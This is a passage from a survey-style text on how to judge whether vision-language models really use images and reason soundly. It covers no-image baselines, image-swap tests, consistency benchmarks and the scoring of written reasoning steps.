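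Ahmed and colleagues added examples with blank or wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsupported answers to such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, models sometimes also refused to answer when the image was valid, and one did so on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the random seed.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages in answers that a model gives when it has the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. In their main comparison, simple classifiers using the model's internal activations could tell these answers from others 57–75% of the time, better than a classifier using only the text of the responses. They hypothesize that models sometimes answer from textual clues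 alone and sometimes build an internal substitute for the missing image, but their evidence is correlational.

Calling an answer mirage-like does not show that the model ignored the image. If a model correctly reads pneumonia off an X-ray but would also have guessed pneumonia without it, Ben-Levi and colleagues would call its answer mirage-like even though the model used the image.

### When the model has the image

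The main reply to the evidence from no-image baselines is that a model that can answer without the picture may still use it when it is there, just as a doctor who could guess the diagnosis from a patient's history may still read the scan. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images.

GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with images and 47.9% without, so the images turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 28% of the questions. It could have used the image on a much larger share, because it may have looked even where it could have guessed. It also scored 67.1% on the 428 questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without images, which would be very hard to do while ignoring the images.

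Changing the picture and checking whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) uses comparisons with a blank image and with no image to decide whether a correct answer should be credited with using the picture. When the researchers swapped the positions of two objects in the picture, a substantial minority of the uncredited answers changed. The comparisons had therefore understated how often the models used the picture.

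*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which had either the same label for the finding asked about or the opposite one. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all its correct answers when the label was the same and change all of them when it was the opposite.

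| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

The reply holds for the top three models, whose answers follow the label of the new X-ray to a fair extent. It fails for LLaVA-Med-7B, which said "yes" to everything, and for Mistral-Small-4-119B, whose answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. A text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than either of these and not far below MedGemma-1.5-4B. Accuracy alone could not have shown which models were reading the X-rays.

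Even the models that use the image kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray showed the opposite. Wrong labels or unclear X-rays may explain some of this, since two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86.0% and 82.0%. But the best system scored 73.0% on those cases, so labels and unclear X-rays don't explain most of the models' errors.

Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about a finding when it had no X-ray, so a no-image baseline would make it look entirely dependent on the picture. Yet 46% of its correct answers stayed the same when the picture changed to one with the opposite label. A no-image baseline can therefore make a model seem to ignore images that it uses, or to rely on relevant evidence that it doesn't use.

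Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, found the same with a more precise method. They took 219 medical images with a visible lesion, such as a polyp, and used an image editor to fill in the lesion without changing anything else. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image. Nine commercial models correctly reported the lesion on 82.9–88.8% of the original images. They still reported it on 41.1–61.6% of the images with the lesion removed, but none reported it on a blank image.

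The models were evidently responding to something in the picture, perhaps the surrounding tissue, but often not to the lesion the question was about. Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion, but the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on 20 erased images that specialists had accepted.

Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported the lesion on only 9.6% of images with the lesion erased and was correct on 84.9% of the originals. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than its base model. A later version, which also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

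## Whether right answers fit the model's other answers

Another way to test a right answer is to ask the model more questions about the same picture. A model that says some bananas are ripe shouldn't also say that they are green. Consistency is how well a model's answers to logically related questions fit together. Measuring it requires only more questions with known answers, so it works on any VQA system, even without access to the model's internal workings.

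More questions help because a shortcut has to succeed on all of them. If reasoning succeeds 95% of the time and a shortcut 78%, as in the earlier example, one right answer raises the probability that the model reasoned from 50% to only 55%. Four right answers raise it to 69%, and ten raise it to 88%. These figures assume that successes are independent, which is often doubtful for a shortcut.

### Questions about the evidence

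Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to know how often models answer a reasoning question correctly but get the visible facts behind it wrong. Their 2020 dataset, VQA-introspect, links about 77,000 reasoning questions from VQA v2 to about 238,000 perception questions, which they call sub-questions.

Crowd workers wrote the sub-questions. After 540 applicants passed a test on telling perception questions from reasoning questions, the researchers kept the 144 who wrote the best sub-questions. For each reasoning question, three workers wrote the perception questions someone would need to answer first, along with short answers. For "Is this giraffe at the zoo?", they asked whether there was a fence and whether the grass was shorter than three inches.

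In a later check, at least two out of three workers agreed that a sub-question was a perception question in 87.8% of cases. The researchers also tested whether workers could answer the reasoning question from the sub-questions and their answers, without seeing the image. At least two out of three got it right for 89.3% of the questions, compared with 52% when they had neither the image nor the sub-questions. The researchers didn't test whether each sub-question is necessary, because that would mean thinking of every possible way to reach the answer.

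They then tested Pythia, a leading model of 2018, on the dataset. Each pair of a reasoning question and a sub-question has four possible outcomes, illustrated here with the ripeness question and a picture of ripe yellow bananas.

| Outcome | "Ripe enough to eat?" | "Mostly green or yellow?" | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | yes | yellow | 50.05% |
| Only the reasoning question right | yes | green | 19.73% |
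| Only the sub-question right | no | yellow | 17.40% |
| Both wrong | no | green | 12.83% |

Pythia got the reasoning question right in 50.05 + 19.73 = 69.78% of the pairs. Its consistency is the share of those in which it also got the sub-question right:

consistency = 50.05 / (50.05 + 19.73) = 71.73%

In more than a quarter of the pairs where Pythia answered the reasoning question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about a fact that the reasoning would normally use. For 9.02% of its correct answers, it got every sub-question wrong.

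If both answers are right, the model may have reasoned from the colour to the ripeness, but it may also have guessed both. If it says "yes" and "green", a shortcut or luck is the most likely explanation, though not the only one. If it says "no" and "green", it may have reasoned correctly from a mistake about the colour. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) defines an answer as consistent if it follows from the evidence the model extracted, whether or not that evidence is correct.

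Selvaraju and colleagues go too far in calling "no" and "yellow" a clear reasoning failure because they had confirmed that the sub-questions are sufficient to answer the main one. The workers in that check read all the sub-questions for a picture, whereas the table counts them one at a time. A correct answer that the grass is short, for example, isn't enough to establish that the giraffe is in a zoo.

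The four figures also show how closely the two answers were linked. Pythia got the reasoning question right 74% of the time when it got the sub-question right (50.05 out of 67.45) and 61% of the time when it got the sub-question wrong (19.73 out of 32.56), a difference of under 14 points. The workers who answered without the image gained 37 points from having the sub-answers. The comparison is rough, since the workers had several sub-answers at once, but it suggests that Pythia's answers to reasoning questions depended only loosely on the facts that people would use.

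Pythia is now of historical interest, but newer models have shown the same pattern. *Do You See Me* (2025), a benchmark of visual perception, also pairs perception questions with reasoning questions, and reports several instances in which models got the reasoning question right and the matching perception question wrong.

### Answers that follow from other answers

A model can call green bananas ripe without strictly contradicting itself. GQA tests for strict contradictions, using questions generated by a program. Each question has a formal representation, so Hudson and Manning could compute which other questions its answer settles. For example, if a red apple is to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple and a red fruit is to the left of the plate.

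To calculate the consistency score, they take each question that the model answered correctly, measure its accuracy on the questions that follow from it, and average the results. They added four other scores:

- Validity is the share of answers that are of the right kind, such as a colour for a question about colour.
- Plausibility is the share of answers that make sense for the object, judged by whether the two occur together anywhere in the dataset. Red and green are plausible colours for an apple, but purple isn't.
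- The distribution score compares how often the model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct, so it penalises a model that gives only the common answers. Lower is better.
- Grounding is the share of the model's attention (the weights it puts on parts of the image) that falls on the region relevant to the question.

| Who answers | Accuracy | Consistency | Validity | Plausibility | Distribution | Grounding |
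|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 97.2% | – | – |
| Best model of 2019 | 54.06% | 81.59% | 96.16% | 84.48% | 5.34 | 82.24% |
| Model with the question only | 41.07% | 68.68% | 96.39% | 87.30% | 17.93 | – |
| Model with the image only | 17.82% | 62.40% | 35.78% | 34.84% | 19.99 | – |

The best model scored 81.59%, so about one in five of its answers to the follow-up questions was wrong. Humans scored 98.4%, although that figure is inflated because it comes from the majority vote of five people on each question. A model that was not given the picture still scored 68.68%, and one that was not given the question scored 62.40%, probably in large part because many follow-up questions have a yes or no answer. The best model of 2019 was only about 13 points more consistent than the model without the picture, the same as its lead in accuracy.

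Validity and plausibility scores give little evidence that a model uses the image. The question-only model scored higher than the best model on both, since judging that apples aren't purple doesn't require a picture. These scores are useful mainly for catching nonsensical answers. Grounding does concern the image, but unlike consistency, it requires access to the model's attention weights. The grounding score also depends on how the model divides up the picture, and it fell to 43% with a coarse grid instead of detected objects.

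### The same question in other words

The simplest related question is a rewording of the original. VQA-Rephrasings, which Ma and colleagues describe in their survey, takes about 40,500 questions from VQA v2 and adds three human-written rewordings of each. In one example, a model's answer changes from "yes" to "no" when "Is it safe to turn left?" becomes "Can one safely turn left?"

The dataset's consensus score, CS(k), is the share of all groups of k phrasings in which every answer is right. If a model answers three of a question's four phrasings correctly, CS(1) is 3/4, CS(2) is 3/6 because three of the six possible pairs contain no error, CS(3) is 1/4 and CS(4) is 0. An answer counts as right if its VQA accuracy is above zero, so one matching annotator is enough.

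More recent models have also changed their answers when the question was reworded or the image slightly altered. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had a language model write ten rewordings of each question and made 27 small changes to each image, such as shifting it by a few pixels. On NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every rewording for 67% of the samples. It gave the same answer under every rewording and image change for only 43%. With larger models, shifting the image sideways by up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

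Stable answers were more often right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was correct on 78.7% of all samples and on 91% of those where its answer never changed, which implies that it was correct on about 69% of those where its answer did change. So most of its unstable answers were still right, and about 9% of its stable ones were wrong.

*OpenView* (2025), a benchmark about what lies outside the edges of a picture, tested GPT-5 on reworded versions of every question, and the model's accuracy in choosing the right option only moved from 63.98% to 62.94%. This is compatible with the previous result, because if a new wording makes some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, the average stays the same while many individual answers change. An unchanged benchmark score is good evidence that the ranking of models doesn't depend on the wording, but weak evidence about whether a given answer does.

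A rewording that reverses the question is a harder test, because repeating the old answer no longer works. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three models answered questions about an object's colour in eight phrasings, and on average their answers matched the answer to the original wording 93.9% of the time. But when the researchers asked which of two objects was smaller instead of which was larger, agreement was 48–54%. A model that compares sizes should reverse its answer every time. Agreement near a half means the two answers were hardly related. The researchers attribute this to keyword matching, which is plausible, but the figure alone can't establish the cause.

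### Credit only for the whole set

Some benchmarks include consistency in the score. *MME* (2023) pairs each image with two yes/no questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Alongside ordinary accuracy, it reports "accuracy+", which counts an image only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50% for accuracy and zero for accuracy+, while random guessing averages 50% and 25%.

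In *MMEvalPro*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to harder questions. They took 2,138 multiple-choice questions from three existing benchmarks and had graduate students write two more for each, one about what is in the picture and one about the knowledge needed. A model gets credit for "Genuine Accuracy" only if it answers all three correctly.

| Who answers | Original questions | Genuine Accuracy |
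|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 72.74% | 62.89% |
| GPT-4o | 64.71% | 30.06% |
| GPT-4o without the image | 52.97% | 8.07% |
| Random guessing | 31.33% | 2.54% |

Without the image, GPT-4o kept more than four fifths of its score on the original questions but only about a quarter of its Genuine Accuracy. Blind guessing therefore earns much less credit under the stricter score, as intended. The stricter score can also change the ranking. On the questions from MMMU, GPT-4o scored higher than the graduate students on the originals (54.85% to 49.21%) but lower on Genuine Accuracy (25.08% to 38.10%).

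Part of the fall is expected, since anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will get three questions right less often than one. If GPT-4o's answers to the three kinds of MMMU question had been independent of each other, its accuracies on them (54.85%, 63.07% and 55.22%) would have given a Genuine Accuracy of about 19%. It scored 6 points more than that. The same calculation for the graduate students gives 27.5%, and they scored nearly 11 points more. Their right answers were therefore more closely linked than GPT-4o's, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the headline scores.

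These models answered without writing out any steps. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) tested four models on pairs of images, with and without written reasoning, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Reasoning raised this score for all four models, but ordinary accuracy fell for one of them, Gemma-4-12B, so whether reasoning appears to help can depend on the measure.

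### Humanity's First Exam

Models from late 2026 get most simple questions right, so researchers have become more interested in how reliably they do so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November, has 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 with an image and the rest text only. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants that change details such as names, clause order or the layout of a picture. The right answer may change, but the skill and difficulty are meant to stay the same.

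Each model answers every question six times. For a question with c right answers out of six, the score is the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right:

score = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers, and C(6, 4) is 15. One wrong answer in six cuts the score to 5/15, or a third. The family score multiplies the scores of its four questions, so it is the chance that 16 answers, four per question, are all right.

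The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the five got at least one right answer in every family, so they could nearly always do the task in some form.

Kelly and colleagues point out that small error rates compound when a model must succeed 16 times. Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time. If its errors had been random on each try, it would have got all 16 right only about 59% of the time. If it had always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the others, the figure would have been about 88%. Its actual family score was 85.8%, so its errors mostly recurred on the same questions. For the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions, and different models often failed on the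 same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Those failures seem to come more from one picture that is hard for models than from a missing skill.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly mistakes about position or direction (31%) and miscounting (23%). The judge, Claude Fable 5.2, was one of the models under test, but a second judge from another developer arrived at 72%. More reasoning effort also helped much less on vision questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon used low effort instead of high, its family score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions. A model that answers related questions inconsistently may therefore be reasoning soundly from something it has misperceived.

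The exam doesn't show that people are more consistent. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models did on a single try, and Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people to repeat questions or answer the variants. The questions are also unrepresentative, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model on a test panel got wrong. People and models do have trouble with different kinds of questions, however. People did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%) on a larger set of candidate questions, while models did the reverse on the final originals, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and algorithms.

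### Other explanations for a contradiction

A model may get a related question wrong because of how the question is worded. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a model might use a banana's yellow color to judge that it is ripe but fail to connect that color with the word "yellow". The answer key can also make a model look inconsistent. For a picture of a boy eating, one of their workers wrote "What food is on the plate?" with the answer "Dessert", so exact matching would count "whipped cream" as wrong. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, has the model describe each puzzle in its own words before solving it, so the test doesn't depend on how sub-questions are worded. A judge checks the description, and the researchers then measure how often a correct description leads to a correct answer. They treat the result as a diagnostic signal, not as proof of what caused an error.

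*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (October 2026) introduces BedBench, in which each object is made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and shown from two opposite sides. One task is to count the blocks of each colour. People got this exactly right 93.3% of the time, and the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples of the task raised its score from 3.0% to 68.6%.

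The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model which colours were most common, which can be worked out from the counts. It was right 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% when the prompt included its own counts as text. On objects where its counts were exactly right, it scored 99.4% from the text and 40.8% from the images. The model evidently understood the question and could infer the answer from the counts. It could also produce the right counts when asked, but it didn't use them when answering from the images. Since the fine-tuning covered only counting, it may have taught a narrow skill that the question about common colours didn't trigger. But the 12 open-weight models in the study had a similar problem without any fine-tuning. Their answers about the most common colours matched their own counts on only 21.6% of objects, although chance would give 2.4%.

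The model may also have reached its first answer from other evidence, such as spots on the banana, so not every wrong sub-answer in VQA-introspect should be treated as a sign of a shortcut. This objection is weaker when one answer logically determines the other, as in GQA and BedBench. Someone could judge the most common colour at a glance without counting, but if that judgement and the count disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

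The most serious difficulty is that a model can be consistent and still use a shortcut. Most bananas in photographs are yellow and most are ripe, so a model that ignores the picture and answers "yes" when asked if the banana is ripe and "yellow" when asked its color will usually be both right and consistent. If the same habit produces both answers, the second adds no evidence, and the probability that the model reasoned stays at 55% however many such questions it answers. A lookup table like Block's could also be perfectly consistent if its makers included the related questions.

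GPT-4o's 8.07% without the image suggests that models seldom guess a whole set correctly without training for it. Training on the related questions could change that. When Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on their sub-questions, its consistency rose from 71.73% to 76.20%. It rose to 76.84% with SQuINT, a training method that also encourages the model to look at the same parts of the image for a question and its sub-question. On a balanced set of sub-questions, used to check whether models were exploiting common answers, Pythia's consistency started at 75.67%, fell to 74.58% after fine-tuning and reached 75.76% with SQuINT. Most of the gain on the original set therefore probably came from learning the sub-questions' usual answers.

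## Scoring the written steps

A model can pass a consistency check by using the same shortcut on several related questions. Most current models also write out their steps, and a process score grades those steps as well as the final answer.

### Choosing a reason from a list

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests reasons as well as answers. It has 290,000 questions about 110,000 movie scenes. A typical question is why one diner is pointing at another while looking at the waiter. The model picks one of four answers and then one of four rationales. It gets credit only if both are right, so random guessing earns 6.25%.

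To make the wrong options hard to spot, the designers used each correct answer as a wrong option for three other questions. A model that saw only the options therefore did little better than chance, but one that also saw the question, still without the picture, did much better.

| Who answers | Right answer | Right rationale | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| Best model, with the image | 65.1% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
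| Text-only model (BERT) | 53.9% | 64.5% | 35.0% |

Adding the image raised answer scores by 11 points but rationale scores by fewer than 3, so the rationale scores, which were supposed to check the reasoning behind the answers, depended less on the image than the answer scores did.

Shared wording explains some of this. *From Recognition to Cognition* describes a second stage in which the model sees the correct answer and picks the rationale. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) found that words shared by the right answer and the right rationale, such as the tags for the people involved, dominate the model's choice. A model can often match the two texts without using the image.

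The second stage also doesn't test the model's reason for its own answer. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) notes that the default test supplies the correct answer even when the model chose a different one. *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) argues that a rationale stage run independently of the answer can't capture how one leads to the other, and gives that stage the model's predicted answer instead.

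The scores support the objection. If success on the answer and success on the rationale were independent, the best model would have got both right on 65.1% × 67.3% = 43.8% of the questions, and it got 44.0%. The same calculation for people gives 84.6%, and they actually scored 85.0%, so the near-independence comes largely from the design of the test. A correct rationale is therefore very weak evidence of how the model found its answer.

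### Comparing steps with a reference

Current benchmarks can grade the reasoning a model writes. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) introduced CRYSTAL, which has 6,372 questions from five existing benchmarks. Each question has a list of reference steps, with an average of 11.6 steps per question.

They produced the references in four stages:

1. Four open-weight models from different developers receive the question, the image and the correct answer, and each writes a list of steps.
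2. A program groups steps that mean nearly the same thing, keeps one from each group and puts them in order.
3. A fifth model checks that the steps are logical, match the image and lead to the answer. If they fail, the process starts again.
4. A human annotator checks the same things and can also send the question back.

Fewer than 5% of the questions needed another round.

To grade a model, CRYSTAL pairs the model's steps with reference steps if their similarity in meaning, which is at most 1, reaches 0.35. Each step can belong to only one pair. Then

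precision = matched steps / steps the model wrote

recall = matched steps / reference steps

Match F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One question asks which way a dog is travelling. Its six reference steps cover a person walking the dog, the direction of the dog's head and body, the motion blur, the leash, and the conclusion that the dog is moving from left to right. Suppose a model writes four steps: a person is walking a dog, the dog's head points right, the sky is grey, and the dog is moving right. All but the step about the sky match reference steps, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and Match F1 is 0.6. If the model had written only that the dog is moving right, precision would be 1, recall 1/6 and Match F1 about 0.29.

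Barrios and Jin illustrate the need for such a score with a picture of three Xbox consoles and the question of which is smallest. LLaVA-v1.6-7B correctly chose the middle one, but its steps include the claim that the middle console is larger than the others. The response gets full credit for accuracy but a Match F1 of 0.15. The contradiction is a good reason to distrust the answer, but Match F1 doesn't detect contradictions as such. It compares the model's steps only with the reference, not with each other or with the model's answer.

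The ranking of models changes a lot under this score. The table shows five of the 20 models that Barrios and Jin tested.

| Model | Accuracy | Match F1 | Precision | Recall | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.99% | 0.612 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 5.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.59% | 0.773 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 7.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.95% | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 17.10 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.35% | 0.564 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 4.64 |
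| Gemma3-4B | 28.65% | 0.618 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 5.72 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 20 models but came eighth on Match F1, while GPT-5-mini came first. Barrios and Jin conclude that accuracy and the quality of reasoning diverge. They may be right, but judging from the table, GPT-5-mini may also score higher simply because it writes more steps. Gemma3-4B, a small model with half GPT-5's accuracy, scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Match F1, though it is unlikely to reason better.

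### Short answers, other routes and loose matches

A model that writes 5 steps where the reference has 12 can't score above 10/17, or 0.59, even if all 5 are correct and sufficient. The prompts make such gaps likely. The evaluation prompt specifies enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler", whereas the prompt for writing references (in the version for photographs of everyday scenes) gives 15 to 20 items as typical. The evaluation prompt also instructs the model to analyse the image silently and not to reveal its internal reasoning. CRYSTAL therefore grades a justification written for the reader, which may differ from the text the model would produce while working out the answer.

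Barrios and Jin cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall of 0.765 as evidence that other models' low recall reflects real omissions. But Gemini wrote 17 steps per question, so its recall shows that a model can cover most of the reference by writing more, but not that a reader needs the steps other models left out.

The reference may also solve the problem differently from the model. In one geometry problem, the task is to compare the shaded areas of three equal squares. Qwen3-VL-32B worked out each area as a fraction of the square, found them equal and gave the right answer. All six of its steps matched the reference, but the reference has 31 steps, including proofs that certain triangles are congruent, so the model scored 0.324. Calculating the three areas and comparing them looks like a good solution, but Barrios and Jin present it as a shortcut that hides a failure of reasoning. They do list as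 a limitation that the references may not capture every valid path.

False steps can earn credit. Gemma3-12B was asked in how many years a country's savings rate was above its average. It misread the average and one of the yearly values, named a wrong year and answered two instead of three. At least four of its eight steps were false, but only two failed to match, and it scored 0.857. The steps were of the right kind (read the values, compute the average, compare, count), and sentence similarity is much better at recognising the kind of step than at checking the number in it.

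The 0.35 threshold makes such matches easier. Barrios and Jin had a person judge 100 pairs of steps without seeing the program's decisions. The person agreed with the program on 84 pairs and rejected the other 16, which the program had accepted. Those 16 were 30% of the 53 pairs the program accepted. The sample deliberately included many borderline pairs, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But the person also rejected 9 of the 25 pairs with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, well above the threshold.

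The models ranked in the same order across 20 combinations of threshold and similarity program, so the ranking is reliable. It could still partly reflect how much each model writes, because such a ranking would be just as stable.

A second score, Ordered Match F1, takes off up to 30% if the matched steps come in a different order from the reference. GPT-5-mini had only 56% of its matched steps in order, which lowered its score from 0.773 to 0.670. Some differences in order are harmless, since it doesn't matter whether someone notices the dog's head or the leash first.

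### Judging steps against the scene

A grader can avoid the problem of alternative routes by checking the steps against the facts in the picture. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) does this with GQA, whose questions come with scene graphs. It uses 899 test questions that depend on spatial relations, such as whether there are kittens to the right of some bread that is to the right of a knife. Almost all have a yes/no answer, which a program scores by exact match. A model that always answers "yes" would be right about 63% of the time.

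Separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the model's reasoning. It receives the question, the correct answer, the scene graph, and the model's answer and reasoning, then rates the reasoning from 0 to 1 for completeness and for what Sousa and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning that the steps rest on spatial evidence in the scene. The faithfulness rating does not measure whether those steps produced the answer. Sousa and colleagues define a model's shortcut rate as the share of its correct answers with a faithfulness rating of 0.5 or less.

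The table gives the shortcut rate for seven of the nine models, the rate with a stricter cutoff of 0.4, and the rate when GPT-5.6 is the judge.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut rate | With a cutoff of 0.4 | GPT-5.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.34% | 58.0% | 29.6% | 69.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.33% | 47.3% | 14.2% | 65.3% |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.34% | 45.3% | 0.3% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.89% | 39.0% | 0.9% | 54.6% |
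| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.88% | 26.0% | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.18% | 24.6% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 85.03% | 22.2% | 2.9% | 46.6% |

The first four models reached at least 79% accuracy, yet the judge rated the reasoning behind 39–58% of their right answers as unfaithful. InternVL3.5-4B and GLM-4.1-9B had the same accuracy, but their shortcut rates differed by 13 points, a difference that exact-match scoring can't detect.

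"Unfaithful" is too strong a word for most of these cases. The judge's instructions define 0.5 as "mostly grounded but with weak/missing support in some step". Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 brings the shortcut rate almost to zero for every model except the two InternVL models, so nearly all of the weak reasoning from GLM-4.1-9B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated in the middle of the scale. Sousa and colleagues defend including 0.5 because this rating typically goes to reasoning that merely repeats the question. For example, when asked whether there was a teddy bear to the right of some hanging bears, one model wrote that there was a teddy bear to the right of the hanging bears. The judge gave this 0.5 and people gave it 0.3 on average. It is fair to criticize that explanation, but they found only 14 such cases in a sample of 198.

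That sample was also their main test of the judge. Six people rated the 198 pieces of reasoning with the same instructions, two people per piece, without knowing which model had written each piece or how the judge had rated it. On faithfulness, the rank correlation was 0.44 out of a possible 1 between two people, and 0.49 between the judge and a person. Sousa and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, but 0.44 is low, so a single rating from either a person or the judge doesn't mean much.

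The judge and people seem to apply systematically different standards, and averaging over several hundred answers removes random disagreement but not this difference. On 56 of the 198 items, the judge gave a low faithfulness rating and people gave a high one. The reasoning on these items was about as long as the reasoning the judge rated highly but mentioned fewer spatial relations (7.7 on average, compared with 10.4). People could see the picture, while the judge had only the scene graph, so people may have accepted reasoning that mentioned too few relations for the judge.

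GPT-5.6, the second judge, put the nine models in much the same order as the first judge had (a rank correlation of 0.88), but it was stricter with all of them and gave Qwen3-VL-8B a shortcut rate more than twice as high. It also ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first judge, higher than that model had ranked itself, so the first judge doesn't seem to have favoured its own reasoning. There is therefore good evidence that InternVL3.5-4B explains its right answers worse than the other models do, but only weak evidence that any particular share of a model's right answers came from a shortcut.

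The length of the written steps was a poor guide to their quality. InternVL3.5-8B wrote about seven times as much as the reference reasoning and had the second-highest shortcut rate. On the kitten question, its output included speculation that the meal was taking place near a body of water, while GPT-5.4 wrote two sentences, placing the bread to the right of the knife and identifying the animals beside it as birds.

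### Scoring a tree of inferences

Reasoning often combines several pieces of evidence, so a list of steps may not be the best way to represent it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *RPTS*, arrange the steps as a tree whose leaves are clues from the image or the text and whose higher nodes are conclusions. GPT-4 rates from 0 to 1 whether each conclusion follows from its premises. For conclusions taken directly from the image, the score depends on how similar they are to the correct description. The total is a weighted average:

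RPTS = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = λ^|h_f − h|

Here sᵢ is the score of a step and h is its height in the tree. The step's weight is largest at height h_f and is multiplied by λ for each level away from it. Wang and Zhang use h_f = 1 and λ = 0.9, which gives slightly more weight to the first inferences from the clues.

A right answer then counts only if its RPTS is at least 0.5. On the 390 problems, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.84 and Llava-Next-7B's from 0.62 to 0.32. The answer is always "agree" or "disagree", so a guess is right half the time, which makes Llava-Next-7B's large drop plausible. The filter also moved InternVL2-76B (0.73 to 0.70) ahead of Llama-3.2-90B (0.79 to 0.66).

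GPT-4's ratings differed from a human's by 0.095 on average over 200 examples, the smallest error of the five models Wang and Zhang considered as scorers. However, because RPTS is a weighted average of the step scores, it can stay high even when one bad step invalidates the argument. Suppose a model misreads the picture (0.2) and then draws two flawless inferences from its mistake (1 and 1). With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, its RPTS is 0.70, so the response would pass the filter if its final answer happened to be right.

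### Can models spot bad reasoning?

Models write the references in CRYSTAL and act as judges in SpatialChain and RPTS, so process scores depend on how well models recognise mistakes. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,997 pieces of reasoning about images, each containing one error that GPT-5 had inserted and human experts had checked was clear. Models had to classify each error as misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, using wrong knowledge, or drawing a bad inference.

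The best of 12 models, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, was right 66.65% of the time, compared with 23.45% for random choice and between 76% and 90% for human experts. When "no error" was allowed as an answer, Gemini fell to 61.39% and LLaMA-4-Maverick fell from 39.46% to 18.13%. LLaMA-4-Maverick evidently accepted a lot of faulty reasoning when it wasn't told there was an error.

These figures don't translate directly into an error rate for judges. A judge only has to notice that something is wrong, which is easier than naming the type of error, and newer models would probably do better. But MMErroR is easier in one respect, because every faulty argument in it ends in a wrong answer, which a model may notice by solving the problem itself. In the cases that matter most for VQA, the answer is right and only the steps are bad. MMErroR also contains no sound reasoning, so it can't be used to measure how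 often a model objects to correct steps.

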